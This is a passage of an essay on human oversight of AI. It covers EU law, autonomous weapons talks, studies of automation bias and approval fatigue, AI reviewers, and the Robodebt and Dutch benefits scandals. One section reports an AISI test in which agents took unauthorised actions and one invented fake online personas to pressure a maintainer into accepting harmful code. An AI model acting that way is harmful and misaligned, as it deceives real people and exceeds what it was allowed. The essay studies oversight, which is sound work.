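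The agency could improve the software so that it reads letters and applies the hospital rule. The system would then track what the legislature wanted. If the developers also accepted responsibility for it, both of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions might hold, even though the official would be as useless as before. An agency can therefore improve control without improving oversight, and the official's presence is not evidence of either.

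Oversight could also improve without giving the reviewer more hours. If one case in sixty has a letter attached and she receives only those, she can spend ten minutes on each in the same working day. Sterz and colleagues say this kind of preselection helps overseers, as does letting them reach their own view of a case before they see the machine's. They also warn that overseers who must justify every override may stop overriding, which is a good reason to drop that requirement or apply it to approvals too. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) discusses the same conditions and adds that designing the job to be more satisfying could strengthen an overseer's intentions, although designers can't do much about overseers whose interests conflict with the role.

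### What European law requires

The European Union has written human oversight into its AI Act. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit. Companies must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. In particular, the overseers must be able to:

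- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match may do the most harm.

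Article 26(2) requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Together with Article 14, it covers most of what Sterz and colleagues ask for, except fitting intentions. They also note that Article 14 mentions understanding a system's output but never its input. That gap would matter in the benefits example, because the hospital letter is an input that the software ignores.

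Neither article sets a minimum time for each case. The official's lawyer could argue that nobody can interpret an output correctly in ten seconds, but the agency could reply that the Act asks only for what is "appropriate and proportionate". Mitchell and colleagues criticise such frameworks for describing what overseers must be able to do but including little about whether they can realistically do it at each decision point.

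Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The rules for most high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* explains. The law did not change the wording of Article 14, but it postponed the article's start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

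One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Companies that follow an official standard can presume that they comply with the Act, so they want to see the standards before they build. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

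Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when a contract requires such a decision, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Even then, there must be safeguards. For contracts and consent, these include the right to have a person intervene and to contest the decision.

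Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 just by adding a human signature. Oversight has to be more than "a token gesture", and the reviewer needs the "authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. The official with ten seconds has the authority but doesn't consider the letter, so under the guidelines her agency is probably making solely automated decisions.

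The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a score predicting how likely she was to repay. When she asked how the score was worked out, SCHUFA gave her a general explanation but kept the details secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no way to get a full explanation from either company, since the lender couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA could say it hadn't made the decision.

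The SCHUFA ruling is based on effective influence rather than formal authority, and effective influence is also the subject of the gradual argument. But it is hard to judge whether a lender "draws strongly" on a score. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score nearly always led to a refusal. Yet a lender may agree with the score nearly every time and still use its own judgement, as a government may with a good adviser. A court would also need to know what the lender's staff read and whether they could have decided otherwise.

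### Weapons talks and the great powers

No treaty requires meaningful human control over weapons, thirteen years after Article 36 took up the phrase. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a conference of its members ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons, because the United States and Russia opposed it. The members instead asked a group of government experts to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it would be binding.

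By one campaign coalition's count, 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the convention works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night from a treaty supporter's viewpoint. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, both expressions were gone, after Russia reportedly objected.

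Russia holds that the existing laws of war cover autonomous weapons. Most participating governments replied that nobody wrote those laws with automated targeting in mind. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the result. Three days earlier, it had urged states, in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force".

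The presidents of the United States and China discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. Donald Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China's account of the meeting said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement after the talks included that point.

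An unwritten promise is easy to deny or reinterpret, but in November 2024 the White House stated in writing that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's wording is also weak, because someone can be involved in a decision yet have little control over it, like the official who approves 2,000 recommendations a day.

### The moral crumple zone

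Officials may be blamed for mistakes they can't prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. An official who takes the blame protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The Nevada referee would be in this position if she had to sign rulings without time to read the files.

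One of Elish's examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, for which many people blamed the plant's operators. A light in the control room had led the operators to think that a valve was closed, but it showed only whether the control system had sent the valve a signal to close. On Sterz and colleagues' account, operators without the necessary information are not morally responsible for failing to act on it, even if their job title suggests otherwise. Unlike a responsibility gap, which leaves nobody to blame, a moral crumple zone leads people to blame the wrong person.

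Real cases are often less clear. In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had a working brake pedal, but investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. They also found that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, had assessed the risks poorly, and had done too little about the boredom that sets in when a car nearly always drives itself. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

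Vasquez had causal power and could have seen the road if she had looked up, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly and had removed a safeguard that might have compensated. Tracing responsibility would lead to the managers who made those choices as well as to Vasquez, but prosecutors charged only her.

Crumple zones may also make oversight worse. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment in which people oversaw a drone, those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the drone's crash. Someone whom an organisation puts in a powerless role to carry the responsibility may therefore not feel responsible, but tracing requires somebody to feel responsible.

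### Who oversees the amount of delegation

All these tests apply to a particular decision or system. Suppose each of a city's forty departments hands one kind of decision to AI over ten years. Every department appoints overseers who meet all four of Sterz and colleagues' conditions and check each decision carefully. By then, all forty systems may run on one company's model, and there may be far too few overseers to take the work back, even though they still know how to do it. This can happen without any overseer doing anything wrong, because nobody was responsible for tracking how many systems relied on the same model or how many people could still do the work.

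European law has the same gap. Companies comply with Article 14 separately for each system, and claimants invoke Article 22 against individual decisions. Even if Premise 3 were false in every office in the city, the city could still become unable to manage without its AI systems, because meaningful oversight makes errors less likely to go uncorrected but doesn't limit how much people delegate.

One reply is that people can oversee rules and systems instead of individual cases. Medicines regulators do something similar when they approve a drug without watching each patient take it. Researchers on autonomous weapons disagree about this idea. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe Roorda's proposal that commanders can keep meaningful control by following NATO's targeting procedures when they plan an operation, even if nobody approves each attack. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns against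 autonomous weapons, insists that a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can control something from a distance and in advance, but they doubt that today's procedures are enough. Before using an autonomous weapon, a general would have to judge whether it could obey the laws of war in that place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether her staff could switch it off in time. Ordering her to consider all this doesn't give her the ability to do it. Sometimes changing the surroundings is easier than changing the machine or the people who control it. For example, a city could give self-driving cars their own lanes if the cars can't deal safely with cyclists.

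In the benefits agency, overseeing the system has a large advantage because an auditor who discovers that the software ignores letters can fix the problem for every claimant, while the official could at best have helped one. But an auditor might also approve software that is wrong once in a thousand cases, and the person it wrongs still needs someone with the power to hear her objection. The agency needs both kinds of oversight. Most of the effort should go into overseeing the system, and people who appeal should get careful human review. This would not satisfy those who think it is wrong in principle for a machine to decide on a human life, because they want a person to make each decision, however good the rules are.

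Overseeing individual systems also leaves the city's problem unsolved unless someone is responsible for all forty. The AI Act will create an EU database that should show which high-risk systems public authorities use, but not how many decisions each system makes or whether anyone could still make them without it. A legislature could ask for this information every year and refuse to delegate further where no alternative remained. Oversight could extend this far, but current law and practice limit it.

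People who rely on human oversight need some reason to think it works. Sterz and colleagues discuss a review of 41 policy documents by Ben Green, a public-policy researcher who wants institutions to provide that reason. Under his approach, a government agency would have to produce evidence that people can actually oversee an AI system before counting on their oversight to make it safe.

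## How well human overseers perform

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies he reviewed expect of them. Officials often failed to recognise bad recommendations, and could make decisions worse when they overrode the algorithm. Green also thought that requiring oversight could do harm by making governments feel safer about using faulty software. He wrote before ChatGPT existed, and researchers have since tested overseers with chatbots and agents.

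### What a person adds to the AI

Human oversight should be judged mainly by whether an AI's decisions are better with a person checking them than without one. Many studies instead test whether people decide better with AI than without it. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone where the person was more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone where the AI was more accurate. An overseer who knows less than the AI will often overrule it when it is right.

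Language models have since become more useful to the people who consult them. A 2024 trial found that GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its own reasoning with the doctor's. The 70 doctors scored 75% with conventional resources. With the AI, they scored 82% when they gave the first opinion and 85% when the AI did. The AI alone scored slightly higher than either group that used it, but the difference wasn't significant. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a similar trial on decisions about patient care, in which doctors with GPT-4 scored higher and took longer than those without it, but didn't necessarily outperform GPT-4 alone.

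In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians sixteen questions each about skin conditions. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI assistant's answer with its citations and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, because they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned only 23 right ones. The published counts imply that the assistant alone would have been right about 87.5% of the time, more often than the physicians who used it.

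The newer trials therefore support giving doctors AI more strongly than they support relying on doctors to oversee it. But an overseer who lowers average accuracy by spoiling a few good answers may still be worth having if she prevents a rare disaster. Experiments in which researchers plant errors are better evidence on this point, because they measure how often people catch the errors.

### Accepting wrong advice

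*Augmentation or erosion?* recounts the best-known medical experiment on automation bias, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. They believed an AI product had suggested a rating for each mammogram, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

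Current AI can have a similar, if smaller, effect even on people who know its weaknesses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. The course didn't prevent automation bias. It may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

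*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether bad advice misleads people more when it seems to come from AI than from a human colleague. More than 1,300 teachers received identical student work with the same inaccurate score, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI system. They were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh score when they thought it came from AI, according to Monash University's *AI blind spot*. The teachers were experts in marking and could see the work themselves, so a lack of skill or information can't explain the difference.

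Some wrong advice is much more persuasive than the rest. In 48 cases in the skin study, a physician had been right and the assistant was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the assistant's citations supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. Physicians who already doubted themselves may have judged the citations more generously. Trusting supportive citations led physicians to give up some right answers, but it made them more accurate overall, because the assistant was right on 93% of questions where most raters found a supportive citation and on 66% of the rest.

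Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first opinion or figure one sees. Everett and colleagues tested for it by randomly assigning doctors to see the AI's diagnosis before or after giving their own. Seeing it first did no detectable harm. Those doctors scored three points higher on average, which could easily be due to chance, and the trial was too small to detect differences much below ten points. The AI was also usually right, so staying close to its answer may have helped.

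The AI's answers showed clearer signs of anchoring than the doctors' did. In the 58 cases Everett and colleagues examined, all three of a doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 3% of the time when the AI went first and 48% of the time when the doctor did. A doctor who asks the AI for a second opinion may therefore feel reassured by a list that repeats her own diagnoses.

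### Losing concentration

People who watch for rare events tend to get worse at it the longer they watch, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth demonstrated this in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), after the Royal Air Force asked why radar operators missed submarines. His volunteers watched a pointer move around a dial for two hours and had to report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half hour.

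Programmers who use AI agents face a less monotonous version of this task. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that automatic checks revealed, and in two it had a silent fault, which passed the checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent faults with a recorded outcome. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

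Visible failures seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task had come in between. These numbers are small. Some faults were also much harder to find than others, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Participants improved over time, catching 28% of silent faults in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. Knowing that they had missed something may have helped enough to outweigh the effect of tiredness.

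Anthropic measured approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading routine requests, before it replaced most permission requests in Claude Code with an AI reviewer. It hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The AI reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

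Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after they had already answered at least fifty requests. People who click quickly reach fifty requests sooner, so some of this drop may reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue. The testers also had little at stake, because the projects weren't their own, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that people don't need to approve every action. But according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the AI company Perplexity also regards approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and Google DeepMind expects attackers to induce it deliberately.

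Fatigue during the session can explain only part of the result, since more than four in five testers approved the dangerous command even near the start. Some may have formed the habit of approving requests in other work, and others may not have recognised the danger. Giving people fewer requests would do little for those who can't tell which command is dangerous.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

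Supervising agents may also make people worse at it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Judging whether each of an agent's steps is safe takes slow, deliberate thought, but a long run of routine approvals encourages quick, automatic responses. Over time, people also lose practice at the work itself, as Bainbridge described, and so become less able to recognise mistakes.

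Mitchell and colleagues suggest that careless approvals could then change how agents behave. Developers train models partly on human feedback, and some judge agents by how often users approve of what they do. If tired people approve anything that looks fluent and confident, training may reward agents for confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim. Even if no developer intended it, these would discourage scrutiny further and make the next round of approvals even less careful.

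| Step in the loop | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People approve agents' actions with little scrutiny | Measured, most directly in Anthropic's experiment |
| Prolonged use weakens the skills that oversight requires | Partly measured, mostly over short periods and with tools other than agents |
| Careless approvals become training data | Inferred from the common use of human feedback in training |
| Training produces agents that discourage scrutiny | Inferred from findings that users prefer chatbots that agree with them |
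| Overseers become more careless as a result | Inferred |

Mitchell and colleagues reasonably call the loop "potential". Developers could also break it at the third step by not training on approvals, or by checking a sample of them against a careful review. AI reviewers like Anthropic's reduce the number of careless human approvals, but the AI reviewers' verdicts could become training data instead. Mitchell and colleagues worry that human feedback would then be even less able to correct the models.

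The name they give the effect is slightly misleading, because people seem to lose skills mainly by no longer doing the work, not by checking it. An overseer who still does some cases herself might lose very little skill, which is why Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI.

They also discuss the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine only returns pages for the user to assess, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. *Looks Fine to Me* has evidence for both sides. Participants with more experience of AI agents were no better at catching faults, so using agents a lot doesn't seem to teach people to oversee them. But participants improved after they saw their results, which suggests that people can learn if someone tells them what they missed.

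People also oversee agents in ways other than approving each step. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the results. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People who reject plans this often are evidently reading them, though the difference may also arise because plans need changing more often. The developers interviewed still took risky shortcuts. Some assumed that an agent would do what its plan described, or that code was correct if it passed its tests.

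### A maintainer who refused

Some reviewers do catch problems. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well several models could solve a cybersecurity challenge. It had deliberately given the AI agents internet access and turned off some safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

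In the most serious case, an agent proposed a harmful change to a public software project. It invented several people online and used them to press for approval from the project's maintainer, the volunteer or employee who normally decides whether to accept changes. The maintainer spotted the harmful code and refused. A member of the public also suspected the code and opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

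The maintainer was probably in a much better position than Anthropic's testers. The change came from a stranger, the maintainer hadn't asked for it, and refusing it didn't delay the maintainer's own work. Someone who asks an agent for help and then has to approve its actions has an incentive to approve them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend separating these roles for this reason.

AISI wrote that several of the attempts came close to succeeding, with the outcome "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier", and it did not treat the refusal as proof that human review works. Its own staff noticed the behaviour only on 28 July, three days after it began, when a general security system flagged unusual data leaving the network. They then ended all the runs within an hour. AISI is now introducing live monitoring of each test and tighter controls on internet access.

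### Remedies

**Deciding first.** Asking people to record their own view before they see the AI's should prevent anchoring, but it doesn't stop them from changing their minds afterwards. Chanda's physicians all answered first and still gave up correct answers. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found much the same when medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 assessments, AI advice moved an expert's estimate across an important threshold, correcting an error 29 times and introducing one 38 times. Time pressure didn't make such reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

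People who form the right view and keep it may still act on an AI's mistake. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors assessed breast scans with misleading AI estimates of risk. In 19.4% of the assessments where they classified the scan correctly, they still chose a treatment plan that followed the AI's mistake. Recording what staff think before they see the AI's answer is useful mainly because it lets an agency count how often they switch from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing it.

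**Keeping judgements independent.** A more promising approach is to hide the AI's answer from people. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) tested a method in which a person and an AI system judge each case separately. If they agree, the decision stands, and if they disagree, another person breaks the tie. This was more accurate than giving people AI advice. An agency would need to pay someone to judge every case from the start, so it would save far less money than by having staff approve drafts. The method would also miss any error that the person and the AI both made.

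*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians used ChatGPT-5.1, with errors planted in its advice on three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light showing how reliable three other AI models rated its advice on each case. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show which addition helped, but only the traffic light could have helped physicians identify which cases to look at more closely.

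**Fewer approvals.** *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking for more approvals can make a system less safe. It describes a reviewer who reads five requests carefully, and another who has stopped reading by the three-hundredth and lets a malicious one through. Anthropic's figures support this up to a point. If testers had given every request the attention they gave the early ones, they would have caught about 17% of the dangerous commands instead of 13.6%. The gain would have been largest late in a session, when they caught only about 5%, but they would still have missed most dangerous commands. Asking people to approve whole plans or groups of related actions may help more, because they can see what the agent is trying to do.

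**Rotation and practice.** Mackworth found that volunteers who alternated half-hour watches with half-hour rests avoused most of the decline. European airport rules similarly limit security staff, in normal circumstances, to twenty minutes of continuous X-ray images. Rotation restores attention but not knowledge, so it would help a tired overseer more than one who had never learned the work. The evidence for practising without AI is more indirect. Among Dissanayake's participants, advanced programmers caught 57% of silent faults and beginners 17%, although the groups had only seven and six people. If skill in the work itself helps people catch errors, organisations have a reason to keep staff doing some of it without AI.

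None of these remedies makes people reliable, and most of the evidence comes from sessions lasting an hour or two, whereas an overseer in an office has to stay alert for years.

### When AI checks AI

AI can be a much more consistent overseer than a person. Anthropic's reviewer blocked about the same share of dangerous commands however long the session had lasted, and it can examine every action. The experiment didn't measure how often the reviewer would block safe commands, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. But it would take many false alarms to outweigh the difference between 89% and 13.6%.

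*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that people and AI work best as overlapping checks, because a hazard gets through only if both miss it:

P(both miss) = P(AI misses) × P(person misses, given that the AI missed).

If people and AI make different mistakes, a person and an AI checker can catch many more errors together than either would alone, even if one of them is mediocre. The same paper cites clinical research in which AI support cut the rate of diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%.

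In Anthropic's experiment, human testers caught almost nothing that the AI reviewer had missed. The AI missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those. Together they would have blocked 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the AI alone. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the AI's, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands the AI missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too.

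Someone also has to check the AI reviewer. A person who sees it make a long run of correct decisions will probably stop looking closely. This is the original problem again, except that errors are rarer and the person has more reason to trust the machine. Another AI system could check the reviewer, but then someone would have to check that system too.

People can escape this regress by testing the checker on cases where they already know the answer. Anthropic did this when it planted the dangerous commands. Its researchers could count how many the AI reviewer missed, which was 11%, without having to stay alert for hours. However, many cases are needed to show that a checker rarely misses errors. A checker that misses a proportion *p* of errors will catch all of *n* independent planted ones with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls below 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. To be reasonably sure that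 a checker misses fewer than one error in a thousand, an organisation would have to plant about 3,000 and see it catch every one.

Known cases cover only the kinds of error someone has thought of, and an AI system may behave differently if it recognises a test. AISI could not be sure how far its agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. An organisation therefore has to keep adding new cases, ideally from real failures, and make them hard to tell from ordinary work.

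Planted errors can also keep human reviewers alert. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in artificial images resembling luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. Airports now add fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags, which gives staff something to find and shows how well they are doing.

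Nevada could use the same method to find out whether its referees get too comfortable with their AI tool, as Senator Daly predicted. Each month, the department could add a few draft rulings that cite the wrong law to every referee's queue, and withdraw any approved ones before they reach a claimant. By the third year, it would know how many the referees still caught.

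## How societies correct mistakes, and how delegation could weaken this

If Nevada's referees stopped catching bad rulings, other people could still fix the problem. A claimant could go to court, a reporter could write about her case, and voters could elect legislators who would cancel the contract with Google. Courts, the press and elections are means of collective correction, by which a society finds and undoes its mistakes. Premise 4 is that delegating to AI weakens these means of correction.

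### Voting out, walking out and speaking up

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper asked how people could organise their institutions to limit the damage a ruler could do. He thought political thinkers had spent too long asking who should rule, since any ruler may turn out to be bad or incompetent. He considered a government democratic if its citizens could remove it without bloodshed, usually through an election. He also wanted governments to change policy in small steps, so that they could see what each step did and reverse it if it failed.

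This is a forgiving standard. A society can survive foolish rulers and bad policies if it can get rid of them in time.

The economist Albert Hirschman described two ways in which people respond when an organisation gets worse (*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, 1970). They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to improve it, which he called voice. Exit sometimes weakens voice. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though lorries competed with them. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, so the railways lost their most persistent critics, while the state covered the railways' financial losses.

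People who need benefits can't take their claim to a rival agency, so they depend on voice, meaning their ability to complain. For a complaint to succeed, someone has to notice the fault, explain it, object to it and have leverage over the agency. If any of these is missing, the others may achieve very little. Different people can fill these roles. A claimant may notice that her payment is wrong, a lawyer may work out why, a newspaper may take up the case, and a court may order the agency to stop.

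### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme known as Robodebt to demand money from people who had received welfare benefits. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), software averaged each person's yearly income, as reported by employers to the tax office, over the fortnights of the year and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the person had to show that they hadn't under-reported their income. If they couldn't, the government demanded repayment.

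Suppose a student earned A$13,000 between July and December, then lost her job and claimed benefits from January to June. The software would average her income over the year's 26 fortnights and count A$500 as earnings in each, including those for which she had truthfully reported earning nothing. The law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight, so she owed nothing.

A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, later investigated Robodebt. According to its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), officers had previously reviewed about 20,000 suspicious files a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. The new scheme targeted 866,857 possible overpayments and kept staff out of the process as far as possible. By late 2016, according to LSJ, it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, as many as the number of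 files officers had reviewed in a year.

The letters left out the responsible division's phone number to force people to reply online. Some recipients had to account for income from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. *Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for the royal commission, estimated that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people.

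Many people noticed the problem, and some could explain exactly what was wrong. The dates below come mainly from the royal commission and from *Learning from the failures of Robodebt* by Victoria Legal Aid, whose lawyers brought the two court cases.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers warn that averaging may not be consistent with the law |
| March 2015 | A Cabinet committee approves the scheme from a paper that doesn't mention averaging |
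| September 2016 | The online system starts operating in full |
| End of 2016 | The scheme faces heavy public criticism |
| April 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, finds the scheme consistent with the law |
| June 2017 | A Senate committee recommends putting it on hold |
| February 2019 | Madeleine Masterton challenges her debt in the Federal Court |
| September 2019 | The government's Solicitor-General advises that aspects of averaging break the law |
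| November 2019 | The government stops raising debts from averages alone, and Deanna Amato's court case establishes that Robodebt is unlawful |

The scheme ran for just over three years after its full launch, and for about five after the lawyers' warning. Detecting and understanding the error added nothing to the correction time, because the lawyers had done both before the scheme began. Nearly all the delay arose because people who could have decided to stop the scheme did not do so.

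A tribunal also repeatedly found the same fault. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that in 431 cases going back to 2016, the tribunal wasn't satisfied that an averaged debt was accurate. It accepted averaging in 114 cases. But each decision settled only one person's debt, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions of this kind, so the department could lose a case, drop that debt and keep sending letters. An appeal would have put the question before a more public body, but the department didn't bring one.

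Officials were at fault as well as software. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officers from another department who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated.

The royal commission nevertheless concluded that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm, as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who was still there, knew the old reviews well enough to see what was wrong with the new ones, and she warned her superiors in 2017. A department that had automated this work a generation earlier would have had nobody like her. But her superiors didn't act on the warning, and her knowledge achieved little because she had no power to make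 them act.

Repairing the damage is taking longer than stopping the scheme did. The Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation in June 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says payments to people who choose an individual assessment should start in mid-2028. Reuters' *Australia agrees to record 309m payout to victims of illegal debt recovery* (2025) put the total cost of repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion. The government had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion.

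### The Dutch benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefit. Its software was more sophisticated than Australia's. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model, in use from 2013, that learned from past cases to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. One of the factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An official reviewed the highest-scoring applications but was given no explanation for their scores.

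Much of the harm came from the way people applied the rules. Parents who couldn't document a small part of their childcare costs often had to repay the entire benefit, which could amount to tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law for years and abandoned it only in October 2019.

Eva González Pérez, a lawyer, began to fight the authority after it stopped paying families in 2014 who used her husband's childminding agency. In 2017, the National Ombudsman reported that the authority had treated 232 families too harshly. The same year, Sandra Palmen, one of the authority's own lawyers, advised that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but her managers set the advice aside. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions, as did journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws. A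 parliamentary committee published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned a month later. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

The government fell without violence, which looks like Popper's mechanism at work, but the prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election two months later and stayed in office. Most voters had never received one of the authority's letters, and an election is a blunt way to correct a policy that ruins a small minority.

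Both cases fit premise 4's emphasis on leverage, but they are weak evidence about AI. Robodebt did simple arithmetic, the Dutch model only chose whom to check, and people designed, approved and defended both systems. In both countries, judges, lawyers, journalists and politicians whom the software hadn't replaced eventually corrected the mistakes.

### What Kulveit and colleagues claim

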